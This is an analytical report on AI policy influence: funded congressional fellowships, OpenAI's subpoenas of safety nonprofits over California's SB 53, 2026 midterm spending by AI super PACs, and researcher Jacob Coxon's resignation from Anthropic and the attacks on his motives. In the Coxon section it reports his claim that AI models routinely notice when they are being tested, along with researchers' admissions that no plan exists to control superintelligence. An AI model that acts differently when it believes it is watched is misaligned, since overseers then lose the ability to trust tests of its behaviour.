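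The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit, ran the fellowships. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, described the process in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). Fellows did about ten weeks of part-time training in how policymaking works. They then talked to offices and think tanks that might host them, and if both sides agreed, Horizon paid for a placement of one or two years. Most fellows earned $105,000 a year and recent graduates $70,000, far less than an AI company would pay. Horizon kept salaries down partly to avoid attracting people who would never accept a government salary afterwards.

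Critics thought a funder with strong views on AI had a conflict of interest in paying people who help write AI law. They also feared that the fellows would steer Congress towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict AI companies immediately. Open Philanthropy's ties to those companies, such as the $30 million it committed to OpenAI in 2017, made this fear more plausible.

Lazzaro also called the influence covert, which is only partly fair. Open Philanthropy had published the names, backgrounds and placements of its first 15 fellows in 2022. Ten worked on AI and five on biosecurity. Only two went to Congress, including a former Nvidia employee in Heinrich's office. Three went to federal agencies and ten to think tanks. Anyone could find this list, but someone who met a fellow in a senator's office might not have known to look for it.

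Open Philanthropy replied that it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative outlet. That describes the later classes better than the first, because Open Philanthropy had invited applications for the 2022 fellowships and promised training and help finding a host. Zwetsloot said he had run the project independently even then, and that Open Philanthropy had housed it only because he did not yet have his own nonprofit.

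Zwetsloot also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that Horizon takes no policy positions, lets fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. These rules would stop a donor from giving fellows instructions, but they would not stop the programme from attracting people who already agreed with its main donor. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Nobody appears to have compared fellows' views with those of other congressional staff, which would be the most direct test.

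The funder's staff hoped to affect policy. Luke Muehlhauser, who led its grants on AI governance, argued in forum posts under the name lukeprog that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years, mostly behind the scenes. His examples included export controls on advanced chips. He did not credit fellows with this progress, but a funder with that view has an obvious reason to pay to train policy staff.

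A later round of the dispute concerned export controls. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act in August 2025. The bill would have given American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. The timing alone does not show that the fellow did, because many politicians want such controls out of concern about China's military.

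The Washington Examiner counted nine Horizon fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. A source close to Horizon said that the fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation of AI. These differences make it less likely that they all work towards one goal. Funding them could still be worthwhile to a donor even if only a few influenced an important bill.

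Horizon's money has also become harder to trace. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, the largest grants Horizon received in 2024 were $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable. Both organisations manage donor-advised funds, so the tax records do not show who chose to give the money. Horizon may know who these donors are and apply its donor policy strictly, but outsiders cannot check whether it does.

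### Fellows with company money

Companies pay for congressional fellows too. In late 2023 the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed six AI researchers in senators' offices, including Schumer's. Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers* reports that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia provided about 35% of the programme's funding. The AAAS said the companies could not influence whom it hired or where the fellows worked.

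The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who was advising OpenAI. He suggested it to the head of the AAAS over dinner in July 2023, and within weeks the association decided to send the researchers. Mundie said he had acted on his own and not discussed the plan with any company he worked for.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called both programmes a conflict of interest. His criticism is more credible because he applied it to both, though the programmes carry different risks. The five companies had a direct financial interest in the laws their fellows might work on, but they were competitors and paid only about a third of the cost. Open Philanthropy had less to gain financially but was Horizon's main source of money at the start, so Horizon would have found it much harder to displease its funder. A senator hosting a fellow from either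 programme could ask them to name the funder at the top of any memo on AI law. This would be easy to do and would help colleagues who had never heard of the fellowship.

### SB 53 and OpenAI's subpoenas

SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less of AI companies than SB 1047 would have. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious safety incidents to the state and publish a report when they release a new model. The largest developers must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send summaries of their risk assessments to the state. The law protects whistleblowers, but it doesn't require audits or let the state block a release.

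Encode, the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047 as Encode Justice, helped draft SB 53. It had three full-time employees. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, had worked on SB 1047 for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy came to Calvin's home with a subpoena from OpenAI, according to Sharon Goldman (2025) in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*. OpenAI also subpoenaed Encode.

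OpenAI issued the subpoenas as part of a lawsuit with Elon Musk, who was trying to stop the company from changing its nonprofit structure. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company.

OpenAI asked Encode about its funders and any contact with Musk. It also asked for Calvin's communications about SB 53 with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group The Midas Project, received a similar demand at his home in Oklahoma. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, partner organisation and former employee his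 group had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to know whether Encode was working with anyone who had a commercial interest in harming OpenAI. He pointed to Encode's support for Musk in the lawsuit, said Encode had not "fully disclosed" its funding, and called subpoenas a normal way to gather information. The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions* quotes an OpenAI lawyer, Ann O'Leary, as saying the groups' backers might own shares in competitors "worth billions of dollars".

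Calvin answered that Musk did not fund Encode, had nothing to do with SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Johnston said that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have replied, "man I wish". The groups also denied ties to Meta, another OpenAI competitor.

Reporters found little evidence for OpenAI's suspicion. The chair of CANI, another nonprofit that opposed the restructuring, lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, and OpenAI suspected a link to Musk, who runs Tesla. The couple who owned the house said they had named the company after their street, which used to be called Tesla Street.

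Encode refused to hand over any documents, saying it had received no money from Musk. By 10 October, Calvin had heard nothing more. OpenAI may have accepted the answer, or it may have decided that the documents weren't worth the damage to its reputation from pursuing three people in court.

### A fair question and an unfair demand

OpenAI had good reason to ask whether Musk was paying Encode. He owned a competing AI company and was suing OpenAI, and Encode had taken his side on some points in court. If he had also been Encode's main donor, legislators should have treated its criticism of OpenAI more cautiously. Google had made a similar point when it noted that its rival Oracle funded a group investigating Google.

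OpenAI could have found out whether Musk funded Encode from a list of the group's large donors and any messages to or from Musk and his companies. Demanding Calvin's private messages about SB 53 as well could expose former employees who had spoken in confidence and make legislators wary of talking to the group. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said in The Verge's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* that the nonprofits would face large legal bills whether they complied or fought. He also found it "really hard" to see how their funding was relevant to the lawsuit.

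The best defence of OpenAI is that lawyers routinely ask for more than they expect to get, because a narrow request lets the other side withhold something important. A competitor can also help a campaign without donating, for example by supplying research or drafting a brief, and a list of donors would not show that. These reasons would justify a request for any work the groups had done with Musk or a competitor, but they do not explain why OpenAI wanted the groups' conversations with legislators about a state bill.

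OpenAI was also trying to change that bill. In a letter to Newsom's office, it had asked California to treat companies as complying with the state's rules if they had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice. Calvin said this could have exempted OpenAI from most of the law. Kwon replied that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only wanted it to match other standards.

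The most persuasive criticism came from inside OpenAI. Joshua Achiam, its head of mission alignment, wrote that he was possibly risking his whole career to say "this doesn't seem great". He thought Musk really was trying to harm OpenAI, so he had no obvious wish to help Musk's side. Because Achiam was speaking against his own interest, his post is better evidence that the tactic was excessive than the complaint from Calvin, who had a campaign to defend. Calvin did wait until Newsom had signed SB 53 before telling the full story, saying he hadn't wanted a fight with OpenAI to distract from the bill's merits.

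### Sacks and Anthropic

On 14 October 2025, days after Calvin's complaint, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic had supported SB 53, and Jack Clark, one of its co-founders, had published an essay describing advanced AI as a "real and mysterious creature" and admitting that he was afraid of it. Sacks said the company was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

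Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied a week later. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among the company's most important customers. He said Anthropic would have preferred a federal law but had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He added that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, as Anthropic had encouraged.

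SB 53 is a poor example of the capture that Sacks described. Its heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest competitors, and very few start-ups train models powerful enough to fall under the law at all. Anthropic announced its support less than a week before the legislature passed the bill, so the company was hardly the main force behind the bill, even if it had privately helped shape the text.

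Anthropic also gave up little by supporting the law. It already published a safety plan and detailed reports on its models, so the law mostly required it to continue. It may have benefited, because competitors could no longer save money by publishing less, and because a reputation for safety helps it sell to cautious customers. A company may sincerely believe in rules it already follows, but asking for them is weaker evidence of sincerity than asking for rules that would force it to change.

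Sacks also had a financial interest, since the venture capital firm he co-founded invests in technology start-ups. But whether Clark's fear is exaggerated depends on what AI models can do, not on either man's investments.

### How much each side spent in 2026

By 2026 both sides were spending heavily on congressional elections. Leading the Future, the industry's largest network of super PACs, wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife, Anna. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. The two networks disagree less than their advertising suggests. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, both support some rules for AI, including protections for children.

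Curi (2026) reported in October, in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that safety groups and individual donors from more than one network had spent $48 million on Democratic and Republican races. Guardrails Alliance, a safety group supported by technology workers, had raised $11.7 million for its super PAC and a related nonprofit. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruism community, started giving because he feared that industry money would frighten politicians into silence.

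Leading the Future had more money, but did not spend it all. In April, the network announced that it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Brockman later withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff objected. The network finished the campaign with just over $20 million left, according to Stan's *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (2026).

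Several other counts each measure something different. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) uses federal filings to add up what the two main networks spent in the primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) counts spending by groups that favour faster AI development. All these figures predate the final reports that campaign committees had to file in early December, so late spending may change them slightly.

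| Amount | What it covers | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| $48 million | Spending by safety groups and individual donors | Curi, mid-October |
| More than $140 million | Money that Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised | Axios, April |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First together, in the primaries | Sledge, late October |
| More than $29 million | Direct spending on candidates by pro-industry groups, without nonprofits | Rouhandeh, late October |
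| $79 million | All AI super PACs, across 68 House and Senate seats | Stan, early November |

Industry's $140 million is money raised and the safety side's $48 million is money spent, so the roughly threefold gap does not measure their relative power. An NPR report carried by WYSU (2026) put Leading the Future's spending at $23.5 million by late June, and Stan reports about $10 million more for the general election. Even with some later primaries added, the total is far below the roughly $120 million the network would have spent if it raised $140 million and had $20 million left. Gifts that never arrived, spending on state elections and general advertising about AI could explain the difference.

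Subtracting the safety side's $48 million from the $79 million total is not a reliable way to estimate industry's spending either, because Curi's figure includes donations by individuals, which a count of super PAC spending would leave out. The subtraction would give $31 million for industry, less than its opponents spent.

Rouhandeh's article names only two candidates who received more than $1 million in support from groups sceptical of AI. It omits Alex Bores, who lost his primary in June after Public First spent about $15 million on him, probably because it covers only candidates who were still running in the autumn.

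It appears that the two sides spent similar amounts on congressional candidates and that industry had much more money in reserve. Industry could also call on other groups. The Next Web (2026) reported that Innovation Council Action, which opposes regulation, had pledged about $100 million.

### How the candidates fared

The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan. Bores, a New York State Assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, a state AI safety law. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First outspent Leading the Future by almost two to one, but Bores lost to Micah Lasher. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten a prominent supporter of regulation, though Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety.

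Molly White, who tracks technology companies' political spending, thought the networks cared less about this one seat than about warning other candidates. In Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), she said whichever side won would use the victory as an example. A politician who saw Leading the Future spend $8 million against one state legislator might decide that a bill on AI was not worth the trouble. The money could then affect laws even where it did not change an election result.

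Leading the Future also lost the competitive general election race on which it spent the most. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". On the same day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". But in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost, so party probably mattered more than which side of the AI debate paid for the advertising. The defeat of industry-backed candidates does not show that voters rejected them for opposing regulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

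Both sides can make their election records look better by counting differently, for example by including safe incumbents who would have won without their support. White's *Election results* covers primaries for 88 seats in which AI or cryptocurrency super PACs had spent money. The groups got the result they wanted in 80 of them, but they had often backed a candidate who was likely to win anyway. According to Sledge, only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October.

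### Donors the public cannot name

Super PACs must publish their donors' names, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Public First Action, the nonprofit connected to the Public First network, does not name its donors. Its representative said that employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and X had given money, but without names, outsiders cannot confirm this or tell how much they gave. Early in the campaign, *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* noted that the source of $3.48 million in spending by the network's super PACs was not public.

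Anthropic disclosed its gifts to Public First Action and said that the group could not use them for elections. The gifts may still free up other money for elections. If a nonprofit has $20 million and plans to spend half on public education and half on elections, a $20 million gift for education lets it spend all of its original money on elections. The restriction works better if the nonprofit has little other money. Amodei also personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, and Anthropic's restriction did not cover that gift.

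Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis, reports that the Leading the Future network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog group said this broke federal disclosure rules. The network did not respond to Sledge's questions.

A year earlier, OpenAI's lawyer had accused small nonprofits of dodging questions about "who is really funding them". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, then became one of the biggest donors to Leading the Future, a network that made its own funding harder to trace. He gave as an individual, and OpenAI did not control the network. But anyone who thought Encode should disclose its donors should want the same from Leading the Future and Public First, which had far more money and were trying to influence elections.

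### Researchers as campaign donors

Some safety researchers donated directly to the campaigns. Curi names Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Aryan Bhatt of Redwood Research among the donors. Federal records identify people who give a candidate more than $200, so a researcher's campaign donation is easier to check than most private grants or shareholdings.

A donation does not make a researcher's technical results less accurate, and it usually adds little to what people already know about the researcher's views. Cerón Uribe's donation may even have gone against his interests, because the president of his company was funding the other side. But Barrios and colleagues found that people trust a study less when its author is a party donor, and trust would probably fall most among the politicians the donation was meant to defeat.

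Spending by safety groups may do more damage, because it can change how legislators see researchers who donated nothing. Guardrails Alliance opposes some Democrats, and others in the party have complained that this could help elect Republicans who are less willing to regulate AI. A Democrat who wins despite this opposition might be suspicious of safety researchers who ask for a meeting. By September 2026, allies of President Trump were also attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism, so researchers could lose the trust of both parties.

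Election advertising also differs from expert advice in that it may give people no information to help them judge whether AI needs regulation. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement by one of Leading the Future's super PACs for Chris Gober, a Republican candidate for Congress. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and mentioned investment in technology to defeat China, but not AI regulation. The super PAC spent about $372,000 showing it, and Gober won the nomination.

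Safety groups could defend their own campaigning by saying that legislators will ignore good evidence if they fear a well-funded opponent. That is a reasonable argument for having a super PAC, but researchers who want people to treat them as experts have good reason to keep some distance from it. A researcher who presents test results to a legislative committee could tell the committee about any large donations and refuse to advise the super PAC on which candidates to support.

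## Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the attack on his motives

On 8 September 2026, two months before the midterm elections, 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. His seven posts became one of the most widely read warnings about AI, and within two days critics were searching his past for reasons to distrust him.

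### What Coxon wrote and who agreed

Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. He said that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sounded calm in the press admitted in private that they were afraid. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but kept going because they expected any competitor to be less careful. He thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, pointed out that Coxon had not called either company's safety work fake, only inadequate under so much pressure.

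The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and the first had 173 million views by 25 September. Lichtenberg's *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (2026) compared this with two similar resignations. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about 1 million. Lichtenberg thought Coxon's timing was better, because most Americans had by then turned against rapid data centre construction. He also described what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible simply because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the number of views is not evidence that Coxon was right or wrong.

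His colleagues' support is better evidence. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one. Two other safety researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, also backed Coxon's account. Lichtenberg described both as Anthropic researchers, but Benton had left about two weeks before. On 13 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him".

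Coxon's colleagues confirmed that people inside the companies feared the technology, but they did not agree with everything he had written, and most of them did not endorse a ban. Hubinger's estimate runs to about 2036, while Coxon's warning was about the end of this decade, and Hubinger added that the risk from present models was low. The day before, Amodei had published an essay that called for slower progress but ruled out halting training. In *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post that compares Coxon's and Amodei's proposals, paddo (2026) concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing".

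The fear was also less secret than the posts implied. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, had asked the US government to support ways to deliberately pace AI development.

Politicians quickly responded with calls for regulation. The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet that called the resignation "an op", cited a count of two governors, seven senators and 13 representatives who had done so. Only three of the 22 were Republicans, including Senator Ted Cruz, who called the risk "scary as hell". Representative Ro Khanna proposed a federal agency and criminal penalties for releasing uncertified models. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, though according to paddo he was already drafting one.

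### What he gave up and what he kept

Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that employees had to stay for six to own any shares. He therefore left with none and had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". Mills noted that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably with their shares secured. Coxon also said he was leaving the industry, which probably means giving up a large salary. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though Mills did not report what the lost shares were worth.

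Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, and The Daily Wire suggested that he might be promoting AI by making it sound powerful. It is hard to tell whether his advocacy would raise or lower the value of those shares. Frightening posts might convince some investors that OpenAI's products are impressive, but the temporary ban he suggested would probably reduce the company's value. He could largely remove the doubt about his motives by promising to give the shares away, much as Dan Hendrycks gave up his stake in Gray Swan.

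Coxon also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors. He worried that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". He did not report hidden misconduct at Anthropic, though headlines called him a whistleblower. His claim that the company was acting irresponsibly rested mainly on his view that the race itself is irresponsible. His admission that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety makes the rest of his account easier to believe, because someone willing to say anything against his former employer would be unlikely to have volunteered it.

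Coxon told TIME that he was inspired by the AI Futures Project, the group that published the "AI 2027" forecast, and hoped to do work "in that vein". Such work would probably pay much less than Anthropic did, so it is a weak financial motive for resigning. But if he took such a job, his income and reputation would depend partly on people continuing to take the danger of AI seriously.

Sources disagree about how long he worked at Anthropic. Some critics say he was there for only six weeks, and paddo cites a Daily Caller report that he joined in July. If he did, and the six-month rule is right, he was about four months away from receiving shares, not two. Fortune made the opposite mistake in its headline for the Associated Press story, which said he had spent three years at "the lab". On any of the critics' dates, most of his inside knowledge of AI companies comes from OpenAI.

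### The case against him

The most careful criticism came from Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who founded SingularityNET and has long disagreed with the safety movement. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) accepted that Coxon was a capable researcher and that his fear seemed "heartfelt". But he argued that Coxon had already believed in the danger when he went to work at the AI companies and had timed his departure, while the public thought he was an ordinary programmer who had become alarmed by what he was building.

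Goertzel cited Coxon's history as evidence. In 2021 Coxon was a fellow at Newspeak House in London, a self-described college of political technology that has reportedly taken grants from two effective altruist funds. In 2022 he reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. The effective altruist careers group 80,000 Hours has for years encouraged talented people to join AI companies and change them from within. Goertzel concluded that Coxon was following this "playbook".

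Other critics focused on how the news spread. Eighteen minutes before Coxon's first post, The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive story quoting him. Within 15 minutes of the post, Encode's general counsel, the AI Policy Network's policy chief and the leader of the AI Futures Project had shared it. All three groups want AI regulation. The Daily Wire quoted a researcher, Parker Thayer, who found that the groups or their affiliates had all received money from Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The amounts ranged from $516,000 to more than $2.5 million.

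By the afternoon of 10 September, the conservative site Townhall was treating Coxon's motives as the news. *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (Bolt, 2026) ran under a headline saying the story had become "a Lot More Complicated". Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* mocked his sudden fame but reported that he could not profit from a higher Anthropic share price. Forlini (2026) did not question his motives but objected that he had not told the public what to do. That criticism is fair whether or not he had ties to anyone, because his posts offered little beyond a possible ban.

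### Checking each charge

The charges differ greatly in how well the evidence supports them.

| Charge | Evidence | How well supported |
|---|---|---|
| He was a fellow at Newspeak House | Goertzel gives the year as 2021, and the writer Brian Chau found Coxon's photograph on its website | Probably true |
| Good Ventures gave him $20,159 in 2022 | The Capital Research Center, a conservative think tank, read it in the foundation's filings | Plausible, but Goertzel calls the exact figure "online gossip" |
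| He arranged press coverage in advance | The newspaper quoted him before he posted | True |
| Safety groups knew in advance | Three officers shared the post within 15 minutes | Possible, but Coxon denies coordinating with others |
| He joined the companies in order to change them | 80,000 Hours gave that advice to many people | A guess about his reasons |
| Anthropic or its investors planned the resignation | Tallinn has funded all three groups and invested in Anthropic | No direct evidence |

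Coxon talked to a newspaper before his announcement, which shows that he planned the publicity. This is normal, and paddo called it a press embargo and said that anyone leaving with a message does it. When Bret Baier of Fox News asked whether he had coordinated the resignation with any third party, Coxon said no. That was not literally true if a newspaper counts as a third party, though he may have thought Baier meant campaign groups.

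The quick reposts are harder to interpret. Coxon's account had almost no previous activity, so it is a little surprising that three policy advocates found his post so fast. One of them may have known it was coming. They could also have seen the Wall Street Journal story, which had been out for up to 33 minutes by the time they posted, and searched for him. Their shared donor is weaker evidence than Thayer suggests, because Tallinn funds much of the field. If his money had reached two-thirds of AI safety policy groups (an invented figure), there would be about a 30% chance that three groups picked at random had all received some.

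The Daily Wire went further and suggested that Anthropic had "deployed" Coxon because it was falling behind OpenAI and wanted rules that would eliminate its competitors. That would mean Anthropic arranged for an employee to call it irresponsible and propose stopping the work that improves its products, while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The Daily Wire conceded that this looked like "self-sabotage". It also treated Hubinger's agreement with Coxon as further evidence of a plot. But admitting that the company has no plan for controlling its future products makes it look bad. If Hubinger had said Coxon was wrong, critics could have used that against him too.

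Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied more generally to such theories. He argued that AI company leaders had given the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts who did not work for those companies were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence against the idea that AI companies invented the fear to sell products, but it does not show whether anyone helped Coxon plan his announcement. Alexander is also a well-known supporter of AI safety laws.

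Some of the personal criticism was wrong. The Daily Wire wrote that Coxon lacked an impressive technical background. Goertzel, who was no friendlier to Coxon's message, reported that Coxon had won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied mathematics at Trinity College, Cambridge.

### Which charges change the weight of his claims

Suppose that everything Goertzel reported about Coxon's past is true. How much this matters depends on which of Coxon's claims a listener is considering.

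Some of Coxon's claims describe what he saw and heard. He told Mills that AI models noticing they are being tested is now "just a daily fact" of working with them. He also wrote that senior people express fear in private. A scholarship in 2022 could not make either claim false. Other researchers can check the first by testing models, and Hubinger partly confirmed the second by describing his own fear in public. Coxon's earlier beliefs might have led him to remember frightening conversations better than reassuring ones, so his account may be an unreliable guide to how common the fear is.

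Coxon forecast that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. If he believed this before he entered the industry, his resignation is weaker evidence that working there would convince a neutral person. His warning would be more like that of an advocate who would have given it in any case, although the shares he gave up still make it more informative than a warning from someone who risked nothing. A listener who raised their estimate of the danger because an ordinary programmer had changed his mind should then undo part of that increase.

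But it isn't clear how much of the public was misled. The Wall Street Journal said in its first story that he had moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, so its readers could tell that he was worried before he arrived. The fellowship and the scholarship also don't establish what he thought about AI in 2021 or 2022. People take scholarships for many reasons, and Newspeak House teaches political technology in general. If he joined OpenAI to make it safer, pretraining was an odd choice, because it mainly makes models more capable.

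Hubinger's support has the same weakness. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) defended Hubinger as sincere, saying that he had spent nearly ten years on this research and had started "long before there was money to be made" from language models. This answers the charge of greed, but it also means that Hubinger, like Coxon on Goertzel's account, was worried about AI before he joined Anthropic. Hubinger was also Benton's manager there, so a listener should not count the two men's forecasts as fully independent.

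Proof that a competitor or donor had paid Coxon to resign, or messages showing that he had invented the private conversations, would be a serious reason to doubt him. His critics produced evidence of neither, and what they did find matters much less. If he received the Good Ventures scholarship, any direct payments from it ended years before he resigned. He could still have mentioned the scholarship and the fellowship in one sentence of his announcement, which would have left opponents less to reveal.

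### Johnston's analysis of the attacks

Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project spent the following weeks studying attacks on Coxon and other safety advocates. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 posts from X and to identify dozens of accounts that promoted the attacks. He then sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. These included calling effective altruism a "doomer cult", tying AI safety to the "woke left", criticising METR, the evaluation group that Benton was about to join, and arguing that existing liability law could replace new regulation. Johnston found that each line was older than Coxon's posts but spiked immediately after them, and he thought Amodei's essay had contributed.

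Many of the busiest accounts had ties to the industry or the government. Johnston named a16z and the industry's political groups Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes Innovation Council Action as "blessed" by David Sacks. Johnston also named the All-In podcast, the White House (which reposted a Pentagon account's call for "Americanism, not effective altruism") and the anti-regulation group Alliance for the Future. Chau, who found the Newspeak House photograph, has led that group. But Johnston also found heavy posting from people with no known industry ties, including the commentators Brian Roemmele and Mike Adams. Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left, dismissed safety fears as industry hype.

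Johnston is a party to this dispute. His group campaigns for more scrutiny of AI companies, and OpenAI had subpoenaed him a year earlier. To his credit, he also reported the critics without known ties, who weaken his case. His sampling is a bigger problem, because he searched for phrases used in attacks and then examined the accounts that used them. This can show that people linked to the industry took part, but not what share of all criticism came from them. He also didn't use the same method on accounts that defended Coxon. Doing so might have revealed similar ties through shared donors and employers.

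A sudden rise in criticism does not prove coordination either. When more than 170 million people see a post that calls for a possible ban on a major industry's work, the post's opponents will respond at about the same time without anyone organising them. One of Johnston's nine lines, the argument about liability law, is an ordinary policy position that a lawyer with no stake in AI might hold.

Johnston and Thayer each found accounts with shared interests promoting the same message within a short time, and each suspected a campaign. A reader who accepts this reasoning about a16z and the White House should also accept it about Encode and the AI Futures Project, or explain how the cases differ. In both cases, the evidence shows that people who already agreed amplified one another, but not that anyone gave them instructions.

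Similar wording would be stronger evidence of coordination than similar timing, because people who independently dislike a bill may well post in the same week but are less likely to choose the same phrases. In January, Johnston (2026) reported in *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* that more than a dozen conservative influencers had published suspiciously similar posts against the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China.

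### Whether the attacks changed public opinion

Johnston cites polling by Blue Rose Research suggesting that the salience of AI, or how much it matters to people, rose more in one week after the resignation than in the previous year. The attacks therefore did not keep the subject quiet, but the polling does not show whether people believed Coxon, because someone who decided his warning was a hoax could still pay more attention to AI.

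The polls that Lichtenberg cites don't help either, because they were about data centres and came before the attacks. In one, 77% of respondents worried about higher electricity prices, which have little to do with extinction. No pollster seems to have asked the same people before and after the attacks whether they trusted safety researchers. Even such a poll could not isolate the effect of the attacks, because Coxon's posts, Amodei's essay and the attacks all reached the public within days of one another. An experiment could isolate it by showing all participants Coxon's posts and only half of them the claims about his past.

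Earlier research suggests the effect would be modest. In the survey by Barrios and colleagues, people lost much less trust in an author who had already taken the same position in a book than in one who had accepted a consulting fee. The critics mainly showed that Coxon might have held his opinion for a long time. They may have done more damage by mentioning money, even though the reported scholarship was years old and came from a charity.

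Johnston thought the attacks were working "in many ways", citing the White House's participation. But Sacks had attacked safety donors a year earlier, while he was the White House's AI adviser, so the White House may not have needed persuading. In the same weeks, however, many members of Congress called for regulation.

### Joe Benton's departure

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR, which tests AI models and has faced questions about its funding and ties. He had planned to explain the move later, but published his reasons on 11 September because of Coxon's resignation.

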